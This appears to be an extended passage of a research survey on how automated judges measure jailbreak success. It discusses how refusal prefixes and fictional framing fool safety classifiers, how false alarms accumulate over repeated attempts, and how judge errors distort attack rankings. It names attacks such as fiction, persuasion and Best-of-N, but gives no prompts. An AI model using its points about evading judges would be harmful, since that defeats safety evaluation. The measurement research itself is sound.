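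One objection is that a refusal changes more than style, since it changes what the response claims to be doing. Zhou and colleagues therefore separately analysed additions that make no new claim, such as disclaimers and moralising comments. These flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o mini's correct labels and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's. The effects are small, and none of the individual effects that led to new errors on harmful answers remained significant in the directional test after correction for multiple comparisons. The objection also doesn't make the large flips correct, because the harmful text was still there. Annotators reviewed 100 flips of various kinds and confirmed 90 as judge errors. The other ten involved responses that JailbreakBench had labelled refusals but that contained usable harmful content.

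The flip rate depended heavily on the wording of the judge's instructions. GPT-4o mini's first prompt already told it to count a response as unsafe if it refused and then gave harmful details. A shorter prompt, which told it to ignore tone and grade only the harmful content, cut the flip rate from 19.9% to 1.7%. Reporting only that GPT-4o mini was the judge therefore leaves out the prompt, which can matter as much as the choice of model.

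### Fictional framing

Some newer results fit the finding that stories cause misses. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight judges the same responses and a rubric with four labels: refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. Of 900 responses from Google's Gemma 3 12B, Claude Opus 5 labelled 19.9% as compliant and Llama 3.1 8B labelled none. Llama still agreed with the study's reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78% of the responses, because most of the 900 were refusals.

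The smaller judges did especially badly on answers framed as fiction. Across two sets of 900 responses, the reference judge labelled 41 such answers compliant. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B labelled none of the 41 compliant, while gpt-oss-20b, which reasons before answering, labelled 37 compliant. The rubric mentions fiction as a possible sign of evasion, although it requires the judge to put substance before form. Bin Safi suspects that the smaller models, which answer with a single word, react to the fictional framing and overlook the substance, but testing that would require changing the prompt.

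This is weaker evidence about style than the rewriting experiment, because the fictional answers had no plain versions for comparison and the reference judge was another model. However, the reference judge doesn't seem to have overcounted compliance. On a sample from the two sets, human labelers found compliance rates of 27% and 28%, while the reference judge found rates of about 15% to 17% on the same items.

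If a judge labels a compliant story as evasion, the success rate falls when only compliance counts as success, but stays the same when any response other than a refusal counts.

### Biases that raise the success rate

When judges treat an apology or a story as a sign of safety, the measured success rate falls, so a model that often apologises before complying will look more robust than it is. Judges can also mistake fluent or technical prose for harmful help, which raises the rate. Convincing but false answers fooled judges in this way in experiments by Yan and colleagues and by Panfilov and colleagues.

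The same thing may have happened with long academic-style answers. *Into the Gray Zone* (2026) compares several judges with human evaluators on 20 such responses. All the judges reported a higher success rate than the humans did, GPT-5 by 25 percentage points (five labels) and Claude 4.5 Sonnet by 15 (three labels). The paper also warns that judges may overlook harmful content in scholarly prose, which would have lowered the rate. Without the same answers in plain language, we can't tell whether the style caused the gap or the judges had a looser definition of success than the humans.

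Crude signals of compliance have little effect on language-model judges. Zhou and colleagues added "Here is the information you asked for" to the start of refusals. A keyword judge changed its label to unsafe for every refusal it had previously recognised, but no language-model judge did so for more than 2.3% of them.

Text that sounds responsible can also raise the measured rate. When Zhou and colleagues added a disclaimer to harmful answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged ten that it had previously missed and still flagged all those it had caught before. A moralising ending had the same effect on Llama Guard 4 for 16 answers. The new verdicts happened to be correct because the answers were harmful. The bias against fake sources that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found would also raise the rate if it applied to single responses, but nobody appears to have tested that.

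### Current frontier judges

We know of no published test of the five artifacts on the strongest current models. Zhou and colleagues used small and mid-tier models to save money and say that their results don't cover frontier judges. Bin Safi's results for Claude Opus 5 are encouraging, but that study compared judges on existing responses without adding artifacts.

In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for a different weakness by changing the definition of safety in their instructions, for example by saying that sexual content was now acceptable. The judges mostly kept to the boundaries they had learned in training. Adding irrelevant explanations to the material had little effect on accuracy, which suggests some resistance to distraction. However, these explanations were not part of a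 model's response and did not imitate a safe or harmful one.

Judges' resistance to new definitions may limit how far better instructions can correct them. Telling GPT-4o mini to ignore tone worked well, perhaps because the prompt relied on a familiar idea of harm. A rubric might help less when a benchmark defines success in an unusual way.

### Favouring the same model family

The experiments on summaries did not show whether self-preference would raise or lower a jailbreak success rate. The best available evidence from safety scoring suggests that judges are lenient towards responses from their own model family, which would lower the rate. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 judge responses from those three models and two others to 500 prompts involving risks to children. They fitted a logistic regression to 7,489 verdicts, with terms for each judge's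 strictness, how often each model's responses were unacceptable, and whether the judge treated responses from its own family differently.

The coefficient on that term was −0.350, which multiplies the odds of an "unacceptable" verdict by e^−0.350, or about 0.70. If an unrelated judge had a 50% chance of calling a response unacceptable, a judge from the same family as the model would have a 41% chance. In a jailbreak benchmark, the same leniency would make a model look more robust when the judge came from its own family. In this study, the leniency did not noticeably change how the five models compared with one another.

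The estimate is highly significant (p = 2 × 10⁻⁹), although the calculation appears to treat three verdicts on the same response as independent, which can overstate significance. The analysis included only one model from each family, so the data can't separate a judge's preference for its own responses from a preference for its family's. The cause is also uncertain. A developer may use the same policy to train a model to respond and to judge what is acceptable, in which case the judge would approve of the model's responses without recognising their source.

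*MHSafeEval* (2026), a study of AI mental-health counsellors, reports no such bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite rechecked GPT-4o mini's verdicts on harmful replies, and the two agreed at similar rates on replies from GPT-3.5 (60%) and Gemini 2.5 (62%). Agreement rates are a poor test, however, because they don't show which judge was more lenient when the two disagreed.

Outside safety, *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that Claude and GPT judges give higher scores for quality to other models in their own families, while Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than expected. Familiarity may explain some of this, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research linking self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. We know of no study that isolates family preference in scoring jailbreak responses, so the CAREBench estimate is the closest available guide to its size.

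## How judge accuracy changes with the attack, the model and the number of attempts

A judge's error rates depend on the responses used to measure them. For example, a classifier that misses more jailbreaks when they read like stories will do worse against attacks that elicit stories and on models that tend to write them. Researchers who validate a judge on one set of responses and use it on another assume that both sets have a similar mix of easy and difficult cases. This assumption is less likely to hold in jailbreak research than in most other uses of a judge, because new attacks are designed to make models write things they would not otherwise write.

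### What differs between one test and the next

Attacks change responses as well as requests. Some lead a model to answer in encoded text or in another language, so Maple and colleagues built their judge to decode such answers before scoring them. If decoding fails, the judge has only gibberish to score and will probably miss the jailbreak. Other attacks leave the answer readable but change its form.

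Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, applied eight attacks to 50 requests on each of three small open models: Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B. They scored the responses by matching refusal strings, with a classifier trained on human preference labels, and with a larger Qwen3 model that followed the StrongREJECT rubric. These are the success rates for three of the attacks and for all eight together:

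| Attack | String matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception (fiction) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| PAP (persuasion) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The attack success rates from the classifier and the Qwen3 judge differ by only about seven points on average. But the classifier counts far more attacks as successful than Qwen3 does when they use low-resource languages (those with little training text, such as Zulu), and far fewer when they use fiction or persuasion, so making either judge uniformly stricter or more lenient would not make them agree.

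Nguyen and colleagues had no reference labels, so most of these disagreements remain unresolved. One can be partly resolved because they read Vicuna's 50 final responses to the low-resource-language attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The classifier had labelled 40 of the 50 successful. Only 19 responses were more than translations, so at least 21 of those 40 successes just restated the request. The same classifier labelled none of the 150 responses to the fiction attack successful. This resembles other judges' problems with stories, but nobody checked how many of those responses were harmful.

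Some harms are also harder to recognise than others, as self-harm was for Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's judges. A validation set that covered every combination of attack, model and harm would have to be very large. The 859 human-labelled responses behind the MLCommons judge came from 15 requests, 10 attacks and 12 models, or about seven responses for each pairing of attack and model. Two of the benchmark's attacks are missing from the set because the team added them after freezing the labelling. Maple and colleagues warn that the judge's error may vary by attack, hazard and model. Three of their eight models produced fewer violations under attack than without one, according to the judge. They list the judge's behaviour among the possible causes, along with real robustness and models that refuse anything that looks like an attack.

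### The coin-flip study

*A Coin Flip for Safety* directly tests how these shifts affect judges. Schwinn and colleagues took 100 requests from HarmBench and collected responses from four open models (Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 32B) under a range of attacks. They and their paid workers labelled 6,642 of the responses. For the main comparison they used a subset of 2,746, half harmful and half harmless by the human labels, so that a judge giving the same answer every time would score 50%. Four automated judges, including the purpose-built HarmBench classifier and JailJudge, then labelled the same responses.

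Many of the accuracy scores were close to 50%. On responses to unaltered requests, the accuracy of HarmBench's classifier ranged from 45% for Llama 3.1 8B to 58% for Gemma 3 27B. Accuracy also differed between attacks, categories of harm and individual requests. The differences between requests matter most for benchmark design. The smaller models' responses were slightly harder to judge than the larger ones'.

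The differences between individual conditions are less certain than the low overall accuracy. Four models and at least four attack conditions make at least sixteen combinations, averaging at most about 170 responses each. An accuracy measured on 170 responses has a 95% margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points, so chance could explain part of a gap like 45% versus 58%.

A judge's accuracy can also be 50% because its cut-off is in the wrong place. To rule this out, Schwinn and colleagues calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen harmful response a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUROC does not depend on the cut-off, and it is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. On Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so moving its cut-off would have helped little. The judges' scores also did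 not rise consistently with the human ratings on the full five-level scale, even after the team averaged the scores of several judges.

These figures differ greatly from those in ordinary validation. Gao measured a sensitivity of 97.4% and a precision of 83.5% for the HarmBench classifier on 596 responses from HarmBench's own validation set.

### What the near-chance accuracy measures

Schwinn and colleagues conclude that judges in adversarial tests do no better on average than chance. But they labelled only responses that StrongREJECT's classifier had already flagged as harmful. This removed the plain refusals, which make up most of an ordinary test and which judges usually get right. The study therefore measures how well other judges can distinguish the classifier's correct detections from its false alarms.

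An invented example shows how much the filter can matter. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful, a first judge flags 180 of the 1,000, and a second judge labels all of them:

| Responses | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 900 |
| Flagged by the second judge | 90 | 72 |
| Flagged by the first judge | 90 | 90 |
| Flagged by both | 81 | 72 |

The second judge correctly labels 918 of the 1,000 responses (91.8%), of which 90 are harmful and 828 harmless. Among the 180 responses that the first judge flagged, the second judge correctly labels only 99 (55%), of which 81 are harmful and 18 harmless. A researcher who saw only those 180 would think the second judge was barely better than guessing.

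The fall in accuracy depends on the two judges sharing their false alarms. In the example, the first judge also raised all 72 of the second judge's false alarms. If the second judge's errors had been independent of the first's, it would have rejected about 92% of the first judge's false alarms and scored about 91%. The near-chance accuracy in the study is therefore good evidence that the judges mislabel many of the same responses, but not that they mislabel half of all responses.

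The AUROC has the same limitation because it depends on which responses are in the sample, though not on the balance between harmful and harmless ones. A judge can rank refusals below answers almost perfectly and still fail to rank the answers among themselves. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge one such effect of filtering out refusals. Responses in their study did not become more harmful as an attack's search for a better prompt went on, and they attribute the fairly high starting level of harmfulness partly to the filter.

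Balancing the sample is easier to defend. Of the 6,642 labelled responses, 1,437 (22%) were harmful, so a judge that called everything harmless would have been 78% accurate on the full set. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 general models as judges and likewise found that agreement figures uncorrected for chance overstate how well a judge discriminates. The preprint of Schwinn and colleagues' paper gives the harmful share as 78%, which must be a slip for the harmless share.

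The 22% is arguably more important than the coin-flip result, because an attack success rate counts flagged responses, and people rejected nearly four in five of those that StrongREJECT's classifier had flagged. Souly and colleagues had found almost no overall bias in their rubric-based judge, which they tested on other models and mostly unsuccessful attacks. Some of the gap may come from different definitions, because the human labellers counted "incomplete information" as an indirect refusal, while StrongREJECT can give partial credit for it. The 22% is also an average over the attacks and models that happened to be in the sample, so it shouldn't be used as the classifier's precision elsewhere. Nobody labelled the responses that the classifier passed as harmless, so the study can't show how many jailbreaks the classifier missed.

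### False alarms over many attempts

In a success rate per request, false alarms accumulate over repeated attempts by the same formula as real successes. If a model never gives a harmful answer and the judge wrongly flags each response with probability f, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in K attempts is

1 − (1 − f)ᴷ.

This gives the success rate a study would report for a perfectly robust model:

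| False-positive rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 40.1% | 99.4% |

A specificity of 99% would be excellent by the standards of published judges, but the judge would still wrongly count this model as jailbroken on 63 requests out of 100 after 100 attempts at each. Misses matter less over the same attempts. If a request draws three harmful answers and the judge independently misses each with probability 13%, it misses all three only 0.2% of the time. A judge that suits a single-attempt test, where misses and false alarms count equally, may therefore be a poor choice for a test with 100 attempts.

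Nguyen and colleagues ran a test of this kind. With one response per request and no attack, Llama 2 7B scored 0% by all three of their methods. When they drew 100 responses to each of the 50 unaltered requests, the rates rose to 100% by string matching, 80% by the trained classifier and 50% by the Qwen3 judge. By the formula, a false-positive rate of 0.7% would be enough to produce the Qwen3 judge's 50% even if no response were harmful.

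Some of the successes counted by string matching were probably real. A manual reading found a real success for about 42% of the requests, though by the reader's own subjective standard. If that figure is roughly right, the model had a real weakness that testing with one attempt didn't reveal, and string matching made it look more than twice as large as it was.

The judge's randomness adds more false alarms. *The Great Pretender* (2026) points out that a judge that samples its verdicts can give different labels to the same response, so a borderline response may be labeled "harmful" by chance. The paper's remedy is to run the judge several times and count a success only if every verdict is "harmful". With three verdicts, a response that gets this label 30% of the time would count as a success only 2.7% of the time.

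The paper goes too far in calling every response that passes all three checks harmful, because a judge that always mistakes a restated request for an answer will make the same mistake on each check. Requiring all three checks to agree also reduces sensitivity, since a harmful response that the judge recognises 90% of the time would pass all three only 73% of the time.

### How many flagged responses make one real success

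The same reasoning also gives the chance that a set of flagged responses includes at least one real success. If a share q of a judge's "successful" labels are correct and the errors are independent, that chance is 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ for m flagged responses. At a precision of 22%, the chance is 22% with one flagged response and 71% with five. Passing 95% takes 13 flagged responses, though the misprinted precision of 78% would suggest that two are enough.

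Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. They found that for some attacks, particularly those that work by repeated sampling, one flagged response was very weak evidence that the attack had succeeded.

*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), of which Schwinn is also an author, examines whether repeated sampling only exploits the judge's weaknesses. It separately checks the cases most at risk of being false positives, where the judge flagged just one of a request's responses. Correcting for false positives lowered the success rate significantly in some settings, but repeated sampling remained much more effective than a single attempt. False positives often affected the results of repeated sampling less than those of a single attempt, because most successful runs contained several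 harmful responses.

The two findings are compatible because the reliability of a recorded success depends on how many responses the judge flagged. If the judge flags 20 responses in 100 attempts at a request, the attack has probably succeeded, but a single flagged response may be the judge's error. A study that stops at the first flagged response can't tell these cases apart.

### Why the errors are not independent

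All of these calculations assume that the judge's errors are independent. But a model's answers to the same request resemble one another, so a judge that misclassifies one is likely to misclassify others.

When false alarms on a robust model cluster this way, the formula overestimates the reported success rate. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 20% of responses to one request in twenty and makes no mistakes on the other requests, so its overall false-positive rate is 1%. After 100 attempts per request, it will almost certainly have flagged each of the error-prone requests at least once, but the reported success rate will be about 5%, far below the 63% the formula predicts.

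For flagged responses, clustering makes the formula overstate confidence. Suppose half of the requests produce only false alarms, and 44% of the flagged responses to the other half are real. The average precision is still 22%, but 13 flagged responses to one request now give only about 50% confidence that at least one is real, because a real one is almost certain only if the request belongs to the better half. If Vicuna had translated a request back into English 13 times and the classifier had accepted every version, the last 12 would have added no evidence to the first.

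Real successes cluster too, since some requests are easier to jailbreak than others. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, one attempt with the fiction attack succeeded on 32% of requests, according to the Qwen3 judge. If each of five attempts had an independent 32% chance of success, at least one would succeed on about 85% of requests. The measured rate was 66%, although with only 50 requests, chance could account for part of the difference.

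Some attacks use a judge to choose what to try next, which breaks independence in a more damaging way. An attack that keeps the prompts a judge scores highly will find some that produce real harm and others that produce harmless responses the judge wrongly scores as harmful. Its false alarms can then accumulate faster than the formula predicts. Nguyen and colleagues disclose that two of the attacks in their study used the same Qwen3 model that later scored the results. Schwinn and colleagues suspect a similar problem in their own data, because neither human-rated harm nor the judges' scores rose consistently as the attacks continued searching.

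### From the best attack to the worst

When a judge's precision varies by attack, it can change which attack seems best, and so which one researchers recommend for testing defences. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, Best-of-N, which samples many attempts, had the highest success rate before correction. When they multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision for that attack, Best-of-N came last.

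Multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision can underestimate an attack that produces many flagged responses per request. Suppose Best-of-N breaks 90% of requests by the judge's count, and the judge's precision on its responses is 20%. The corrected rate is 18%, less than the 25% for a rival attack with a 50% success rate and 50% precision. But if each request counted as broken had five flagged responses and the judge's errors were independent, the chance that at least one was real would be 67%, and the corrected rate would be about 60%. If the attack stopped at the first flagged response, 18% would be the fairer estimate. The reversal in the study is a good reason to distrust the original ranking, but ranking attacks properly would require the number of flagged responses per request.

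The number of attempts can change which attack ranks higher, even with the same judge. Nguyen and colleagues first gave the fiction attack one response per request on Vicuna and a rewriting attack five separate searches, and rewriting led 64% to 32%. When they gave the fiction attack five responses and rewriting one search, the fiction attack led 66% to 16%. They changed both the responses and the searches at once, so it isn't clear which mattered more.

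### Judges that are wrong together

If one judge is unreliable, an obvious response is to ask several and trust the cases on which they agree. Schwinn and colleagues measured agreement with what they call the Judge Concordance score. If p is the share of judges that label a response harmful, the score is

S = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H is the entropy of the split, which measures how uncertain the verdict is. With four judges, S is 1 when they are unanimous, about 0.19 when they split three to one, and 0 when they split evenly. The score is cheap because it needs no human labels.

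Schwinn and colleagues compared average agreement among the judges with their average accuracy for each of the 100 requests and found no clear relationship. On several requests, the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently contradicted the human labels, so a jury vote would have given the wrong answer by a wide margin.

Schwinn and colleagues also looked for responses that are difficult for judges in general. For each judge, they measured accuracy on the responses that the other three judges had all got wrong, using human labels as the reference. Judges with overall accuracies of 51% to 59% were right on only 17% to 30% of these responses, and on 34% to 45% of those that exactly one other judge had got right. If the judges' errors had been unrelated, their accuracy should have stayed near its overall level. The researchers infer that the responses themselves are hard to judge.

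A simpler explanation fits the numbers about as well. Suppose four judges ignored the text and each answered "harmful" at random 80% of the time. On a balanced set, each would be right half of the time. Three such judges would all be wrong about 51% of harmless responses and less than 1% of harmful ones, so the responses that all three got wrong would nearly all be harmless. The fourth judge, which usually answers "harmful", would be right on about 21% of them. Where exactly one of the three was right, the fourth would be right on 32%. A shared bias towards one label can therefore produce much of the pattern without any response being intrinsically hard, although the judges' errors would still be shared.

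### Keeping only what is easy to judge

JudgeStressTest, one of two datasets Schwinn and colleagues built from these results, contains 971 responses on which at most one of the four judges matched the human label. Developers can use it to check quickly whether a new judge repeats the old ones' mistakes. A high score can be misleading, because judges that share a bias fail mostly on one kind of response. If most of the 971 responses are harmless, for example, a judge could score well by rarely flagging anything. Reporting accuracy separately for harmful and harmless responses would reveal this.

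ReliableBench keeps the 41 of the original 100 requests on which the judges were most accurate. Their average accuracy on these is 70%. The preprint gives the average before this selection as 57% in the text and 53% in a caption, so the improvement is either 13 or 17 points.

Part of that improvement would appear even if all 100 requests were equally hard to judge, because choosing the 41 with the highest measured accuracy favors requests on which the judges did well by chance. If the 2,746 responses were spread evenly, each request would have about 27, and chance alone would raise accuracy on the top 41 by roughly 5 to 9 points, depending on how much the judges' errors overlap. Schwinn and colleagues checked that the selected requests remained easier to judge on average across attacks and models, but new responses to the same 41 requests would provide a cleaner test. Even if the whole improvement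 is real, a judge that is wrong on 30% of a balanced set is unreliable.

The discarded requests aren't a random sample of harms. A request may be hard to judge because checking the answer takes expertise, because the harm is a matter of degree, or because models tend to comply halfway. Schwinn and colleagues worry that existing evaluations favour harms that are easy to classify and overlook subtler or more serious ones. A benchmark restricted to easy requests would have that bias by design. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of the 41 easy requests and 40% of the other 59. The true success rate on the full set is 27.7%, but the restricted benchmark would show 10% even with a perfect judge. A developer who trained against it could improve the score without reducing harmful answers to the other 59 requests, which account for most of the harmful answers in the full set.

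Selecting requests by a judge's verdicts can also let in requests that no model really answers. To choose the MLCommons requests, Maple and colleagues ran candidate requests on 12 models and kept those for which the automated judge labelled at least two responses unsafe. They then favoured requests that the most models had handled safely. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of safe responses, a request that no model really answers has about a 12% chance of getting at least two unsafe labels and passing the first filter. The second step would then favour it, since requests with exactly two unsafe labels rank highest. Two people made the final choice, but their criterion, clear and direct wording that would suit the attacks, would not screen out such a request.

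An easy subset may still be useful for comparing models cheaply, as long as nobody presents its success rate as the rate for the whole set. Researchers could instead keep the other 59 requests and have people label the responses. Souly and colleagues paid $1.84 per label. At that price, labeling one response to each of the 59 requests would cost about $109 for every pairing of attack and model, and labeling 100 attempts at each request would cost nearly $11,000.

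## How judge errors change the reported success rate

A study's reported attack success rate depends on the true success rate and on the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The judge flags most of the attacks that succeeded and some of those that failed, so

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

The first term is the share of attempts that the judge correctly labels successful, and the second is the share that it wrongly labels successful. The table applies the equation to 1,000 attempts and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.84. Gao's results for HarmBench's classifier imply almost exactly these values.

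| True success rate | Successes the judge finds | False alarms | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 158 | 17% |
| 20% | 194 | 128 | 32% |
| 40% | 388 | 96 | 48% |
| 84% | 815 | 26 | 84% |
| 100% | 970 | 0 | 97% |

When attacks on a model almost never succeed, the reported success rate is still 17%, and nearly all of that comes from the judge's false alarms. The reported rate would be 16% even if every attack failed, so improving the model cannot bring it any lower. It is correct only when about 84% of attacks succeed, because the judge's 25 or so misses then cancel its 26 false alarms. Above that point, the reported rate is too low.

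The same errors can make a defence look much less effective than it is. Suppose a defence cuts the true success rate from 20% to 2%, while the rate measured with the judge falls from 32% to 18%. The defence stops 90% of the attacks that would have succeeded, but it appears to stop fewer than half.

### Differential error and false rankings

Fixed error rates distort the size of a difference between two models but not its direction. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models, subtracting one reported rate from the other gives

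reported difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference.

For the judge in the table, the factor is 0.81, so a true difference of 10 points shrinks to about 8. Any judge that does better than chance has a factor above zero, so apart from random variation it will rank the two models correctly.

Differential error removes that protection. Suppose the bakery tests two chatbots that each truly leak a recipe in 20% of attempts. When the first chatbot resists, it explains why the recipe is a secret and talks about treacle and the history of gingerbread. The second declines in one sentence. A judge could easily mistake some of the longer refusals for leaks. If its specificity is 0.84 on the first chatbot and 0.95 on the second, with a sensitivity of 0.97 on both, it will report success rates of 32% and 23%, even though the chatbots are equally secure.

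The judge can also make the more secure chatbot look less secure. If the first chatbot leaked in only 15% of attempts, its reported rate would be 28%, higher than the 23% reported for the other chatbot, which actually leaks in 20%. The two would look equally secure only if the first chatbot's true rate fell to about 9%.

A larger test makes this problem worse. With 1,000 attempts on each chatbot, the gap between 32% and 23% is more than four times its standard error, so it would be highly statistically significant even though the true success rates are equal.

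The effect of a difference in the judge's error rates depends on the true success rate. When two models have the same true rate, a difference in specificity changes the reported gap by that difference multiplied by the share of attacks that fail. A difference in sensitivity changes it by that difference multiplied by the share that succeed. The 11-point difference in specificity therefore creates a gap of about 9 points when 20% of attacks succeed, but only about 2 points when 80% do. Unequal false alarm rates matter most when comparing robust models, while unequal miss rates matter more for weak models or strong attacks.

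Differential error can come from anything that affects a judge's accuracy and differs between the models or attacks being compared, such as a habit of apologising, a fictional style, a developer shared with the judge, or safety training. If only one of two developers trains its model to give safe answers that look like compliance, as in the OpenAI and Anthropic testing reports that Panfilov and colleagues cite, the judge will raise more false alarms for that model and make it look less safe than it is.

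### Four judges on the same 596 responses

Gao applied four judges to 596 responses from HarmBench's validation set, each labelled by three people. One was HarmBench's own classifier, and the other three were small general models that received a short rubric and answered yes or no. The published precision, recall and number of successes found by each judge are enough to reconstruct the counts. The success rates below are calculated from Gao's figures and do not appear in the paper.

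| Judge | Correct "successful" labels | False alarms | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 270 | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 263 | 52 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 | 41 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47 | 3 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16 | 2 | 3% |

Four papers that each used a different one of these judges could have described the same model behaviour as anything from nearly harmless to mostly harmful. Gao writes that the classifier's false alarms inflate the success rate by roughly its false-positive rate of 16%. That is true when almost every attack fails, but on these responses the inflation was only 8 points, because there were fewer failures to mislabel and the classifier also missed seven successes.

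The two Qwen models have excellent precision and would look like the best of the four judges if a paper reported only precision. Of the 18 responses that Qwen2.5 3B flagged, 16 were harmful, but it missed 254 other harmful responses. At that sensitivity, the reported success rate would be about 6% for a model on which every attack worked. A true difference of 50 percentage points between two models would shrink to less than 3, which random variation could easily hide.

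These results are weak evidence about good general-purpose judges. The three general models are small, Gao compressed them to 4-bit form to fit a free graphics card, and nobody tuned the rubric to them, so its wording may have caused some of the misses. The compressed classifier's labels matched the original version's on 98.7% of responses, but that doesn't show how compression affected the other models. The classifier also had an advantage because HarmBench built the dataset to validate it. When Gao put a refusal sentence in front of harmful answers, all three general models reversed many of their correct labels, while the classifier's labels barely changed.

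### Changing only the judge in a vulnerability scanner

The clearest way to measure a judge's influence is to keep the responses fixed and replace the judge. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) did this with Garak, an open-source program that runs batches of known attacks on a model and reports how many succeed. Most of Garak's built-in judges are simple rules that look for particular strings. The researchers ran 25 categories of attack on three models and collected about 23,000 responses. They then compared Garak's labels with those of Grok 4.1, a general model given a written rubric.

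The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories. That threshold is demanding, since two judges that were each right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would disagree on nearly 6% of responses. It is more worrying that the judges disagreed on more than half of the responses in six categories, including 97% in the category called "Misleading".

Two judges can disagree on many responses and still report similar success rates. Suppose that, out of 100 responses, the first judge alone flags 20 and the second alone flags another 20. They disagree on 40% of the responses but report the same success rate. The gap between their rates is the difference between the share that only the first judge flags and the share that only the second flags, so it can't exceed the share on which they disagree.

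Erez and colleagues report that success rates can vary by up to ±33% depending on the judge. They calculated the half-width of each uncertainty interval as the share of responses on which Grok disagreed with a third model, GPT-5.2. The success rate would move that far only if every disagreement ran in the same direction. In the study's human check of 200 responses, GPT-5.2 disagreed with the annotator on 14, or 7%. It marked ten of these as successes when the annotator did not, and missed four that the annotator marked as successes, so the two success rates differed by only 3 points.

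To estimate which judge was better, Erez and colleagues treated GPT-5.2's labels as the reference. In the 22 disputed categories, Garak's judges agreed with these labels on 72% of responses and Grok on 89%. Some of Grok's advantage may come from its similarity to GPT-5.2, since both are general models following a broad rubric. The human check offers some reassurance, but it relied on one person, the paper's first author.

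Garak's judge for "Misleading" matched the GPT-5.2 reference only 2% of the time. Random guessing would match about half the time, so the judge must have systematically disagreed with GPT-5.2, perhaps because the two applied different criteria. In four other categories, Garak's judges matched the reference more often than Grok did. Replacing all of Garak's judges with Grok gave slightly lower overall accuracy (89.3%) than replacing 17 of them (89.9%).

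### Changing the scoring method but not the model

In Mu's comparison of six judges, the five that need a general language model all used the same one, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model modified so that it would not refuse to read harmful text. Differences between those five therefore come mainly from their instructions and scoring procedures.

One of the two test sets contains 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, none of them an explicit refusal. People labelled 73 successful, or 22.1%. The published accuracy and F1 scores (F1 combines precision and recall into one number), with the false-positive rate or precision, are enough to work out the counts for three of the judges:

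| Judge | False alarms | Misses | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 10 | 6 | 23.3% |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 15 | 8 | 24.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 30 | 18 | 25.8% |

JailbreakBench's judge made three times as many errors as JADES, but the two success rates differ by only 2.5 points because most of the errors cancel. The choice of judge could still matter a great deal when comparing attacks, because the cancellation depends on the mixture of responses and may not hold for each attack separately.

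The second test set shows that the direction of the error depends on the share of attacks that succeed. The set includes refusals, but people labelled about 53% of its responses at least partly successful. JADES reported about 50%, which is slightly too low, whereas its figure for the first set was slightly too high. Its sensitivity was about 91% or 92% on both sets, and its false-positive rate was between 4% and 6%. By the equation, a judge with error rates like these overcounts when fewer than about a third of attacks succeed and undercounts when many more do. Describing a judge as "lenient" or "strict" is therefore incomplete without the success rate in the test set.

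### Eight judges with the same rubric

Bin Safi instead kept the rubric fixed and changed the model that applied it. He altered each of 100 harmful requests separately with nine kinds of attack and sent the results to two open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B. Eight judges sorted each set of 900 responses into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The table gives two success rates for each model, one counting only compliance and the other counting everything except refusals.

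| Judge | Complied: Qwen2.5 | Complied: Gemma 3 | Did not refuse: Qwen2.5 | Did not refuse: Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 0.0% | 38.4% | 20.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.7% | 0.9% | 52.4% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.1% | 5.7% | 61.4% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.2% | 7.4% | 54.8% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 14.2% | 52.0% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% | 58.7% | 32.6% |
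| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 17.9% | 58.9% | 35.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% | 61.2% | 34.3% |

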